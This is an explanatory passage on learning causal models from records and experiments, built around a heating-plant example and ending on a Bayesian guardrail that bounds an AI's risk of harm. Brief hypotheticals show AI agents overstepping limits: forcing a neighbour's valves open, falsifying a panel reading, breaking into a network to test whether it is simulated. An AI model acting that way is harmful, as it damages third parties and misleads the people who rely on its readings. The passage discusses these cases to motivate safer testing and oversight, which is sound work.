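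The theorem on goals recovers the true transition probabilities because it assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible in the real environment. If the theorem instead assumed that the agent did nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, the same procedure would return that model, whether or not it was correct. Observers who trust that an agent is competent without checking could therefore mistake its errors for facts about the world. To check, they would need to know how well other choices would have worked, and anyone who knew that for every intervention would hardly need the agent in order to learn the causal model.

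### Agents that see only part of their environment

The 2025 theorem requires a deterministic agent that observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two options of an either-or goal always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing.

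This version holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent must still pick the option that is more likely to succeed, although it may never find out whether it succeeded. The result fails if the goals refer only to observations. Suppose an agent saw only the plant's panel. If it were good at goals about the true pressure, it would reveal something about the pressure, but it could be perfect at goals about the number on the panel without knowing anything about the pressure.

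*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents whose regret is low on average but not necessarily on every goal. The agent bets on whether some observation will follow a sequence of actions. A bet for or against the event reveals little, since the agent should bet on it whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Observers learn more by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps, an agent that gives the event a probability of 0.9 prefers it to nine of them. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and no regret therefore give a typical error of at most about 0.05.

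These estimates concern what the agent will observe, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi also proves that even knowing exactly what each action does would not settle counterfactuals, as in the previous section's coin example.

A model may also be accurate only for the actions an agent normally takes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe a hidden state that one action resets at random and another holds in place, while the agent gets noisy readings of it. Each reading of a held state adds evidence about it, so a model that covers every sequence of actions must distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief. If the agent never holds the state more than twice before a reset, a finite model is enough to predict everything that actually happens. Researchers who find a compact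 model inside an agent should therefore not assume that it can predict the results of actions the agent never takes.

### Finding decisions and goals by intervention

All of these methods require some knowledge of what the agent is trying to achieve. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find this out by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

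In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice that makes it slip the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, it will go left instead.

The method represents such changes by giving each variable an extra node for its *mechanism*, the rule that determines it. Experimenters alter one mechanism at a time and record which others respond. They then use two tests to label the variables:

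- A variable matters to the agent for its own sake if the agent still responds to changes in its mechanism after experimenters have cut off the variable's effects on everything else. Getting the cheese passes this test. The mouse's position fails, because the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese.
- A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds in this way, but stops responding once the variable itself has no effects. The mouse's choice passes, since it has no reason to adapt a choice that changes nothing.

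The same approach could distinguish two agents at the plant that both write a 1 on the panel, one because it wants high pressure and the other because it wants a high number. Suppose the number is a set point, and engineers rewire the pump so that a 1 lowers the pressure. Once both agents learn this, the first will write a 0 and the second will keep writing a 1.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct decisions and utilities under strong assumptions. Experimenters must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule, and every agent must learn of each change, respond optimally and break ties consistently. It is hard to check whether an agent has learned of a change. An agent that keeps writing a 1 after the rewiring may not care about the pressure, but it may also not know about the rewiring or not believe it happened.

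The result also depends on what counts as the system. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater were turned into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. On this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same usually applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Experimenters can retrain it in an altered environment, but they would learn what the training process selects for, which may differ from the goal of the policy already in use.

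## Evidence that can separate equivalent models

The heating plant's records fit three causal graphs, and longer records would not change that, but an experiment lasting about half a day can tell the graphs apart. Suppose an engineer flips a coin every hour to set the water pressure (W) high or low, and records the number on the panel (G) and the flow to the neighbouring building (H). In the set-point graph, G→W→H, only the flow changes with the pressure. In G←W→H, both the flow and the number change with it. In G←W←H, only the number does. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* uses three graphs of the same shape and also finds that randomising the middle variable separates them.

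Setting the number by coin flip is less informative. The pressure responds if the number is a set point, but nothing responds to the number in the other two graphs, so this test can't tell those two apart.

The number of trials an experiment needs depends on how quickly each trial changes the odds between the two models. If the number is a set point, the pressure matches it 90% of the time, and if it is a reading, 50% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of a set point by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the number is a set point, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368 per trial. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 means a growth of ln 100 ≈ 4.605, which takes about 13 trials. Luck can change the result of so short a run, since 12 matches in 13 trials give odds of 231 to 1, but 11 give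 only 26 to 1. An engineer who could see only the flow, which matches a set point 82% of the time, would need about 21 trials.

Flipping a coin is safer than always choosing a 1. If the engineer set a 1 in every trial and the weather turned cold, the cold might raise the pressure, and the rise would look like an effect of the panel.

Randomising the pressure also tests the assumptions behind the three graphs. If the influences cancel or the log has selection bias, as described earlier, neither the number nor the flow will vary with the coin flip. To notice the selection bias, the engineer would have to look at every hour, including those the data-cleaning script throws away.

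### Equivalence under interventions

*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) defines two graphs as interventionally equivalent if they allow exactly the same combinations of distributions across a set of experiments, so those experiments cannot distinguish them. Two graphs are equivalent in this sense if they have the same adjacencies and unshielded colliders, and if, for each experiment, they still have the same adjacencies as each other after deleting the arrows into the variables it sets.

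At the plant, setting the number (G) deletes any arrow into G. The graph G→W→H keeps both arrows, while G←W→H and G←W←H keep only the arrow between W and H, so those two remain equivalent. Setting the pressure (W) deletes any arrow into W. This leaves W→H in the first graph, both arrows in the second and G←W in the third, so no two remain equivalent.

The theorem requires that, for each variable, at least one dataset was collected while nobody was setting it. Hauser and Bühlmann explain why with two variables. If experimenters set X1 in all their data, they can find out whether X1 influences X2. But if X2 doesn't respond, they can't tell whether X2 influences X1 or the two are unconnected. Staff who had always dialled in the panel's number themselves would have the same problem, because they would never have seen how it changes when nobody sets it.

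The pressure experiment is less decisive when hidden common causes are possible. Five patterns then fit the plant's records, and the table lists which other variables respond in each.

| Pattern | Setting the pressure moves | Setting the number moves | Setting the flow moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| G→W→H | flow | pressure and flow | nothing |
| G←W→H | number and flow | nothing | nothing |
| G←W←H | number | nothing | pressure and number |
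| G↔W→H | flow | nothing | nothing |
| G←W↔H | number | nothing | nothing |

If changing the pressure affects only the flow, the number on the panel may be a set point, or an unlogged thermostat may drive both the number and the pump. The panel is useful only in the first case, and setting the number would show which case is true. An experiment on the panel is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to know what the panel does, although the pressure experiment separates more graphs when there are no hidden causes.

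### How many experiments are enough

The plant's records had already ruled out all but three of the 25 possible causal graphs on three variables. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) work out how many experiments it takes to identify a graph on N variables with no prior knowledge of it.

An experiment that sets one of two variables shows whether that variable influences the other. If the other doesn't respond, the arrow between them could run the opposite way or be absent. To find out which, experimenters must either set the other variable in a separate experiment or observe the pair with neither one set. Observing the pair this way shows whether an arrow joins them, but by itself often doesn't show the arrow's direction. An experiment that sets both variables shows nothing about the pair.

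If each experiment sets a single variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is greater than two. In the worst case, fewer are not enough, even if the experimenters choose each experiment after seeing the last result.

Randomising many variables at once, each independently, reduces the number of data sets needed for N variables to about log₂(N) + 1. For example, eight variables can be labelled with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. All three experiments randomise the variable labelled 111, so finding arrows that point into it requires a fourth data set, recorded without intervention. The total is four, compared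 with seven for single-variable experiments. For a thousand variables, the total is 10 instead of 999.

If each experiment can set at most k of the N variables, and k is less than half of N, the worst case takes (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) experiments. For 64 variables, that is 19 experiments when k is 8 and 63 when k is 1, compared with 7 when there is no limit.

These figures count experiments, not the trials within each one. They also assume no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would be enough if some causes were hidden. Hou, Park and Li (2026) prove in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* that, with both hidden causes and selection bias, setting each measured variable in turn is enough to determine the ancestral graph, and that in the worst case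 it is necessary. Their procedure needs at most 2.5 × N² statistical tests, while earlier ones could need exponentially many. They apply it to experiments that alter one gene at a time in lung cancer cells, where selection is hard to avoid because laboratories discard unhealthy cells.

Some questions require setting two variables together. Suppose the number is a set point, and we want to know whether it also affects the flow by a route that bypasses the pressure. Setting only the number moves the flow whether or not that route exists, so we must hold the pressure fixed while varying the number. Conditional independences in the records could also answer this, but only if we assume faithfulness. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) examines what experiments can show without using such independences, and describes classes of graphs that no experiment on k or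 fewer variables can tell apart.

#### Checking somebody's answer

Experimenters can often manage with fewer experiments than the worst case requires, because they have observational data and an expert to consult. In *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022) find the fewest experiments needed to check an expert's choice of graph from an equivalence class. The experiments need only test the *covered* arrows, those whose two ends have the same direct causes apart from each other. Reversing a covered arrow leaves the independences unchanged, so for each one, some experiment must set exactly one of its ends.

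If the installer says that the plant's number is a set point, only G→W is covered, because G has no direct cause and W's only direct cause is G. W→H is not covered, because G directly causes W but not H. Setting either the number or the pressure will therefore check the installer's answer. If the installer says that the pressure drives both the number and the flow, both arrows are covered, and setting the pressure is the only single experiment that can confirm this.

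Wrong expert advice does limited harm in this procedure. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) proves that no graph in an equivalence class takes more than twice as many single-variable experiments to check as any other. Experimenters who start by checking bad advice therefore run at most twice as many experiments on this check as they would have needed to check the true graph, although they may then need more to find it.

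### When an agent's own actions count as experiments

By Kori and Russo's conditions, described earlier, the log of an agent in operation can be misleading unless the agent acts at random or on inputs that it records. This is true even though the agent sets variables all the time, as an experimenter would.

Suppose the number on the panel has no effect on the pressure, and an agent sets it to 1 in 80% of cold hours and 20% of mild hours. Half of all hours are cold. The pressure is high in 80% of cold hours and 20% of mild ones, whatever the number. In the log, the pressure will be high in 68% of the hours when the number was 1 and in 32% of the hours when it was 0. If the agent recorded the temperature, it can compare cold hours when the number was 1 with cold hours when it was 0, and it will find no difference in pressure. If it didn't, it will probably conclude that setting the number changes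 the pressure.

A software agent has an advantage over a human operator because its designers can log everything that enters the program, and hidden causes can influence its choices only through those inputs. But if the agent always makes the same choice from the same inputs, its log offers no way to compare different choices under the same conditions. For example, if it set the number to 1 in every cold hour, the log would contain no cold hour with a 0. So some random variation in its actions is useful even when every input is logged.

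Varied behaviour can also help an agent work out which variables to put in its model. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that a robot which learns clearly distinct ways of moving can recover features of its surroundings from camera images, under certain assumptions about how its movements change those features. It recovers them only up to a linear transformation, so a plant agent that learned this way might end up with two mixtures of pressure and flow instead of the two separate quantities.

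#### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that affects agents trained to predict what an expert will do. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

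Now the program chooses a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have inferred with equal certainty that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The correct calculation uses do(box 1), which removes the usual influence of the prize's location on the choice. The chance of winning is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

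The correct calculation also depends on the causal model. Suppose instead that somebody waits to see which box the expert opens and always puts the prize there. The records would be identical, but the program would now win every time. Ortega and colleagues point out that reversing this one causal arrow makes the uncertain result of the intervention certain. A few rounds of play would separate the two models, since the program would win only about half the time in the original one.

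In a longer example, a program imitates an expert at a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the program treats its own choices as evidence, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss on that arm then cuts the odds to a third, but they are still double what they were before the choice, so the program becomes more confident in an arm each time it loses on it.

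Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of program. The programs that conditioned on their own actions settled on the best arm in one run and spent most of the other two on a bad arm. The programs that treated their actions as interventions were mostly choosing the best arm by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

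The error does not arise if the agent sees everything the expert saw, and it matters little if later observations reveal what was hidden. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to remove the error through training. The agent chooses its own actions, and an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. This requires a live expert because recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. Once the agent acts differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

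#### Language models and their own words

A language model's actions are the words it produces, and its observations are the words it reads from other people. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. To avoid this, a model must distinguish its own words from other people's, although both are the same kind of text.

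Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, find that language models can distinguish their own text from other text after the training that turns them into assistants. The models' entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued other text. In a stricter comparison, models read their own and other models' answers to the same questions. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. A model that had only learned to predict text from the web showed almost no difference.

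This is evidence that assistant models have the information needed to treat their words as actions, but not that they use it correctly. A model that grows more confident after reading its own words might be carrying out a plan it already made, which would be reasonable, or it might be taking its earlier statements as proof that they were true. Testing for the second possibility would require hiding a fact from the model, letting it guess, and measuring whether the guess changed its estimate of the fact.

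### Evidence from records alone

To tell equivalent models apart without an experiment, the agent needs either records that contain more than one fixed table of frequencies, or assumptions that let it use features of the table beyond its independences.

#### Time order

Causes precede their effects, so if the plant logged every second and the number always changed before the pressure, the number could not be a reading of that pressure. But time order does not rule out hidden common causes. The unlogged thermostat might set the number at once and the pump a few seconds later. A log may also record when an instrument reported a change instead of when the change happened. If the flow meter reports every minute and the pressure gauge every second, the pressure will usually seem to change first, even if the neighbour's draw drives the pressure.

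#### Stability across environments

Records from different conditions can help even if nobody intervened. Suppose the neighbour's draw drives the pressure, and in winter the draw is high 80% of the time instead of 50%. The pump responds to the draw as before, so the pressure still matches the flow in 90% of hours with high flow and in 90% of those with low flow. But the probability of high flow given the pressure changes. It rises from 90% to 97% in hours with high pressure, and from 10% to 31% in hours with low pressure.

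If the pressure drives the flow, winter must have changed both how often the pressure is high and how the flow responds to it, in exactly the proportions that leave the reverse relationship, from flow to pressure, unchanged. It is simpler to suppose that winter changed only the draw. This argument assumes that causal mechanisms usually change separately. If the staff also adjusted the pump every winter, both relationships would change, and the comparison would not favour either direction.

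*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes *invariant causal prediction*, a method that uses this idea. To find the direct causes of the pressure, the analyst tries every set of other variables as predictors and keeps the sets whose relationship to the pressure is the same in both seasons. In the winter example, the analyst keeps the flow alone and the flow with the number, and rejects the number alone and the set with no predictors. The flow is the only variable in both of the sets kept, so the method names it as a cause.

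With tests at the 5% level, the method returns a false cause at most 5% of the time, provided the seasons don't alter the mechanism that determines the pressure. If winter changed nothing, every set would pass, including the empty one, and the method would return no causes. A related method, BACKSHIFT, subtracts the covariances in one environment from those in another. In a linear system, this removes the influence of any hidden common cause that stays the same, but not the influence of one that changes with the season.

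#### The shape of the noise

Two graphs that imply the same independences can still predict differently shaped data distributions under some assumptions about the disturbances. LiNGAM (the *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model*) assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus an independent disturbance that is not normally distributed. Under these assumptions, data collected without intervening determine every arrow.

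*AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) explains the idea with two variables, and a numerical version shows how it works. Let X be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + e, where the disturbance e has the same distribution and is independent of X. An analyst who knows only the data tries both directions:

- Predict Y from X. The best straight line is Y = X, and the error Y − X is just e, which is independent of X.
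- Predict X from Y. The best straight line is X = Y/2, and the error is X − Y/2. When Y is 2, X must be 1, so the error is exactly 0. When Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, and so can the error.

In the second case, the error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y. An independent disturbance could not behave this way, so Y does not cause X. If X and e had both been normally distributed, the errors would have been independent in both directions and the data would have fitted either. The mathematical basis for this is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent quantities are independent, every quantity that appears in both must be normally distributed.

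*DirectLiNGAM* (2011) extends the comparison to many variables. It looks for a variable that is independent of the errors from using it to predict each of the others, and places that variable first in the causal order. It then subtracts the variable's influence from the rest and repeats the search.

LiNGAM cannot help with the plant's records, which contain only highs and lows. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* shows that, without further restrictions, a model with an independent disturbance can reproduce any table of two categorical variables with either variable as the cause. Some restrictions that work for several categories do not work for only two. If the staff had logged pressure and flow as continuous measurements, LiNGAM might work, but hidden common causes and measurement errors could distort its results. It would also need a great deal of data if the disturbances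 were nearly normal.

Other assumptions can replace the one about shape. If every disturbance in a linear system has the same variance, the variable with the smallest variance must come first in the causal order, even if the disturbances are normal. This assumption depends on the units of measurement. Converting the pressure from bar to kilopascals multiplies its variance by 10,000 and could move pressure from first to last in the inferred order. A curved relationship between cause and effect can also reveal the causal direction, if the disturbance adds to the effect without otherwise changing it.

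All these methods replace an experiment with an assumption about disturbances, and that assumption can be only partly tested with the same data. The methods are most convincing when there are reasons beyond the data to believe the assumption.

### Documents and inspection

Opening the panel and following the wire may be the quickest way to learn what the plant's number does. If the wire carries a signal out to the pump's controller, the number is probably a set point. If it comes from a pressure sensor, the number is a reading. This evidence does not depend on frequencies, so it can distinguish models that fit all the records equally well.

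Inspecting the mechanism can settle some questions that no experiment on actions can. Experiments with the panel could not distinguish a disturbance that reverses the pressure from one that makes it stick high or low. An engineer who found a valve that sometimes jams would know that sticking was the right explanation.

A document describes how somebody intended the plant to work, which may differ from how it works now. For example, a contractor may have disconnected the pump years ago without updating the drawings. Inspecting the actual wire avoids this problem, but inspection can confirm an influence more easily than it can rule one out. To rule one out, the engineer has to find every relevant connection, and the thermostat that sets both the number and the pump might communicate by radio.

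Reading an AI system's code or configuration is the equivalent of following the wire. It can show whether a reward program reads the panel or the pressure sensor. It is less useful when a trained neural network lies on the path, because the network's code does not show what it has learned to respond to.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent could also decide for itself what to test. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent for environments where the causal graph depends on the situation. Pushing a door opens it when it is unlocked but has no effect when it is locked, so an agent that has met only locked doors will leave out the arrow from pushing to opening. Similarly, the heating plant's panel might control the pump in manual mode and display the pressure in automatic mode, so an experiment in one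 mode would give the wrong answer about the other.

The agent sorts situations into groups and estimates the probability of each causal arrow within each group. It earns a reward for reaching situations where its estimates are most uncertain. In those situations, it sets one variable and checks whether this makes another variable's next value more or less likely.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment of linked objects, measuring how well it predicted what would happen in unfamiliar states. Either one object influenced several others (a fork) or each influenced the next (a chain), and 2, 4 or 6 of the objects showed irrelevant noise. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with and without the step that checks arrows by intervention. FCDL is an earlier method that also learns separate graphs for separate situations.

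| Structure and noisy objects | With intervention checks | Without them | FCDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 57.8 |
| Fork, 4 | 50.5 | 43.5 | 49.3 |
| Fork, 6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Chain, 4 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Chain, 6 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.1 |

The checks helped in the fork, by 3.5 to 15 percentage points, but made almost no difference in the chain. Results varied between runs by several points or more, up to about 14 in the first row, so the smaller differences mean little. Intervening improved the agent's causal model in some conditions but left it far from reliable, since even the best version was wrong more than a third of the time.

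The agent's curiosity reward depends only on the agent's uncertainty. It has no term for the harm an experiment might cause, so the same agent at the heating plant would force open the neighbour's valves as readily as it would turn a dial.

### The cost of asking

Some experiments require the agent to do what its designers want to avoid. The test described earlier for separating the box from the camera involves showing the camera a false number. Likewise, an agent can learn whether the plant's panel is a reading by overwriting it, but if it is, the agent has falsified a measurement that other people may rely on. An AI system unsure whether a network is simulated could break into it and wait to see whether anyone complains, but if the network is real, the system would find out only after causing harm.

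The designers can make the panel test less dangerous by running it themselves, warning whoever reads the gauge, and logging which values are false. Choosing the number by coin flip also removes one temptation for an agent rewarded for each 1. The panel normally shows a 1 half the time, so the agent would earn no more on average during the test than before it.

Given a cost for setting each variable, Choo and colleagues' method can find the lowest-cost set of experiments that checks a proposed graph. But the cost may depend on which graph is true, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. In two of the plant's graphs, lowering the pressure makes the neighbour lose heat, but in the third it doesn't. A cautious experimenter would use the highest cost that any of the remaining graphs implies.

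#### A simulated copy

Trying the action in a simulation is safe, but it can't show which graph is correct, because the plant's records don't determine the causal arrows and the programmer has to choose them. If the programmer assumes that the number is a set point, raising it will raise the simulated pressure, even if it wouldn't in the plant. Simulating all three graphs is still useful for planning, because it shows which real experiment would separate them and how long it would take.

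A physical copy, by contrast, would test the actual mechanism. For example, someone could connect a spare panel of the same model to a spare pump on a workbench. This would not show how the neighbour's building responds, or whether somebody had wired the installed panel differently.

#### A small, reversible test

An experimenter might nudge the pressure, changing only how it responds to its causes, instead of forcing it, which cuts it off from them. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) notes that both kinds of intervention separate the same graphs when passive records are also available. This does not hold for systems with hidden variables, where cutting a variable off can reveal more, according to *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025). Forcing the pressure removes the influence of hidden causes on it, which a nudge leaves in place.

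Gentle tests take much longer. Suppose a nudge makes the pressure high in 40% of hours instead of 50%. If the flow follows the pressure, it will be high in 42% of hours. Distinguishing 42% from 50% with odds of 100 to 1 takes about 360 hours on average, and the neighbour loses about 29 hours of high flow over that time. Forcing the pressure low would give the same odds in about 13 hours, and the neighbour would lose about 5 hours of high flow. Halving a small nudge halves the harm per hour but roughly quadruples the number of hours, so the total harm roughly doubles.

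A gentle test is therefore safer only if large changes do disproportionate damage, as when pipes freeze, or if someone monitoring the test can stop it early. At the plant, the coin-flip experiment is better than either. The pressure is normally high half the time, so setting it by coin flip gives the neighbour as much heat as usual on average, though not necessarily when they need it most.

A test isn't necessarily reversible just because the agent can restore the pressure afterwards. If the test leaves a neighbour without heating for a night, returning the valve to its old position doesn't undo that. To decide in advance whether an action can be undone, an agent needs to know what the action affects, which again depends on the causal model.

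#### Asking someone who knows the wiring

Asking the installer disturbs nothing and may settle the matter in a minute. Suppose the installer gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whichever answer is right. If the set point and the reading were equally likely beforehand, the installer's answer makes the odds 9 to 1. Getting that much evidence from the panel itself takes about six trials on average. If a second, equally reliable person agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1, provided the two people's errors are independent. If both learned about the panel from the same outdated drawing, the second answer adds no evidence.

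The agent should also ask through a channel that its own actions don't corrupt, which is the principle behind decoupled feedback. An operator who judges the pressure only by the panel will report high pressure whenever the agent writes a 1, so the agent should ask somebody who has seen where the wire goes. If that person says the number is a set point, the agent can check the answer with about 13 trials on the panel. If the number is actually a reading, those trials will have changed only the display.

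## Choosing an action when the evidence does not decide

Sometimes an agent at the heating plant can't ask anyone who knows the wiring, and a test would take too long or do too much harm. The agent must then act without knowing whether the number on the panel is a set point (G→W→H) or a reading (the other two graphs).

Waiting for longer records will not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models A and B after some data are:

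P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If both models give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds do not change. An agent that starts out 70% sure of a set point will still be 70% sure after a century of passive observation.

The agent can still become more confident in a model without learning anything that favours it over its equivalents. Suppose it starts by assigning a probability of 25% to each of the plant's three graphs and to G→W←H. The records rule out G→W←H, so the probability of each of the other three rises to 33%, but they remain equally likely.

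This calculation assumes that the probabilities inside each model are known. If the agent has to estimate them, it also needs a prior over them. Equivalent graphs can then assign slightly different probabilities to the same data. Any resulting shift in the odds depends on the agent's prior beliefs about which mechanisms are typical, and it levels off as the number of records increases.

### One decision under several rules

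Suppose the agent can write a 1 on the panel for the next hour or leave the panel alone, and an hour of high pressure is worth 1 unit. If the number is a set point, writing a 1 raises the chance of high pressure from 0.5 to 0.9, an expected gain of 0.4 units. If it is a reading, the pressure doesn't change, and the false number misleads the staff, a loss of 1 unit.

| | Set point | Reading | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
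|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.3 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave the panel alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a set point, writing a 1 is worth 0.4p − (1 − p) = 1.4p − 1 on average. An agent that averages over the models therefore writes only if p is above 1/1.4, or about 0.714. An agent that maximises its worst-case payoff leaves the panel alone whatever p is. So does an agent that minimises its largest regret, where regret is again the shortfall from the best option in the same model.

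At even odds, learning which model is correct before acting is worth 0.2, because the agent could then write a 1 in the half of cases where writing helps. This value is highest, at 0.286, when p is at the threshold. If the agent faces the same choice every hour for a year, even a fairly demanding test will be worth running.

The rules lead to more varied choices if the penalty for the false number is only 0.3. The worst-case agent still leaves the panel alone. The agent that minimises regret now writes a 1, because its largest possible regret is 0.3 if it writes and 0.4 if it does not. The averaging agent writes if p is above 0.43, so its choice depends on its prior. It writes if it gives "set point" and "reading" equal probability, but not if it gives each of the three graphs equal probability, which makes p one third.

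### Averaging in causal decision theory

Averaging over causal models has a long history in philosophy. David Lewis's *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, evaluates an action A by a sum over *dependency hypotheses*:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K), summed over every hypothesis K

Following Lewis, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes each hypothesis K as a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present actions. P(K) is the agent's probability for K, and V(A, K) is the value of action A if K is true. V can itself be an average, because even a set point leaves a 10% chance of low pressure.

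A dependency hypothesis can be less detailed than a causal graph. Writing on the panel has the same effects in both graphs where the number is a reading, so those graphs count as one hypothesis for this decision. An agent that could also open the neighbour's valves would have to treat them as two.

Lewis's formula also determines which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that an expected utility requires the probability of a state *if* one performs an act, and that this "if" needs interpreting. An agent that used the observed frequency, P(W=1 | G=1), would expect a gain of 0.4 from writing a 1 even if it were certain that the number was a reading. The formula instead weights the effect of writing under each hypothesis by the agent's probability for that hypothesis before it acts.

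Some philosophers have proposed building decision theory directly on causal graphs and interventions. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* argues that fixing three problems with this proposal leads back to roughly the theory of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Under either theory, the agent has to supply the probabilities of the hypotheses, and can't use the records to correct them when the models are equivalent.

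### Bounding harm with a cautious theory

Averaging can hide a serious risk if the true model has a low probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a safer basis for a *guardrail*, a program that blocks an AI's action if the risk of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions amounts to a vote, which fails if the member who is right is in the minority. But the highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk. Since some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues then take account of each theory's posterior probability (its probability given the data).

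The first result applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk this theory predicts, because the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any other. Another theory can then have a higher product only by predicting more harm.

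This argument assumes that every theory is a distinct distribution over the observations, which excludes equivalent models. Without that assumption, the bound can fail permanently. Suppose the plant's agent is considering lowering the pressure, and harm means low flow to the neighbour. The agent gives G←W←H a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two graphs 0.05. The predicted risk is 0.5 in G←W←H, where the pressure doesn't affect the flow, and 0.9 in the other two. Multiplying each graph's probability by its predicted risk gives 0.45, 0.045 and 0.045, so the guardrail uses G←W←H and reports a risk of 0.5. If the pressure does drive the flow, the true risk is 0.9, and longer records will never correct the error.

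#### When the observations depend on one another

The result for dependent observations does allow equivalent theories. It relies on the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this posterior to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If the price had a probability above δ of rising by a factor of 1/δ, buying at the start and selling after such a rise would be profitable on average.

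The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest risk that any kept theory predicts is then an upper bound on the true risk.

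At the plant, the three graphs' shares are 1, 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 and 0.05. With α = 0.04, the guardrail keeps all three and correctly reports that the risk could be 0.9. With α = 0.1, it keeps only G←W←H and reports 0.5. This method handles equivalent models well if α is small enough, because passive records never lead it to drop one in favour of another.

Whoever chooses α does not know which theory is true. If the true theory's prior could be as low as 0.05, 90% confidence requires α below 0.005, and 99% confidence requires α below 0.0005. A smaller α includes more far-fetched theories, which can raise the bound but never lower it. A simpler bound does not require selecting a set of theories. It equals the largest product of posterior probability and risk, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. This bound can be useless, because with the plant's figures and 90% confidence it is 0.45/0.005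 = 90, and no risk can exceed 1.

#### Harm and recorded harm

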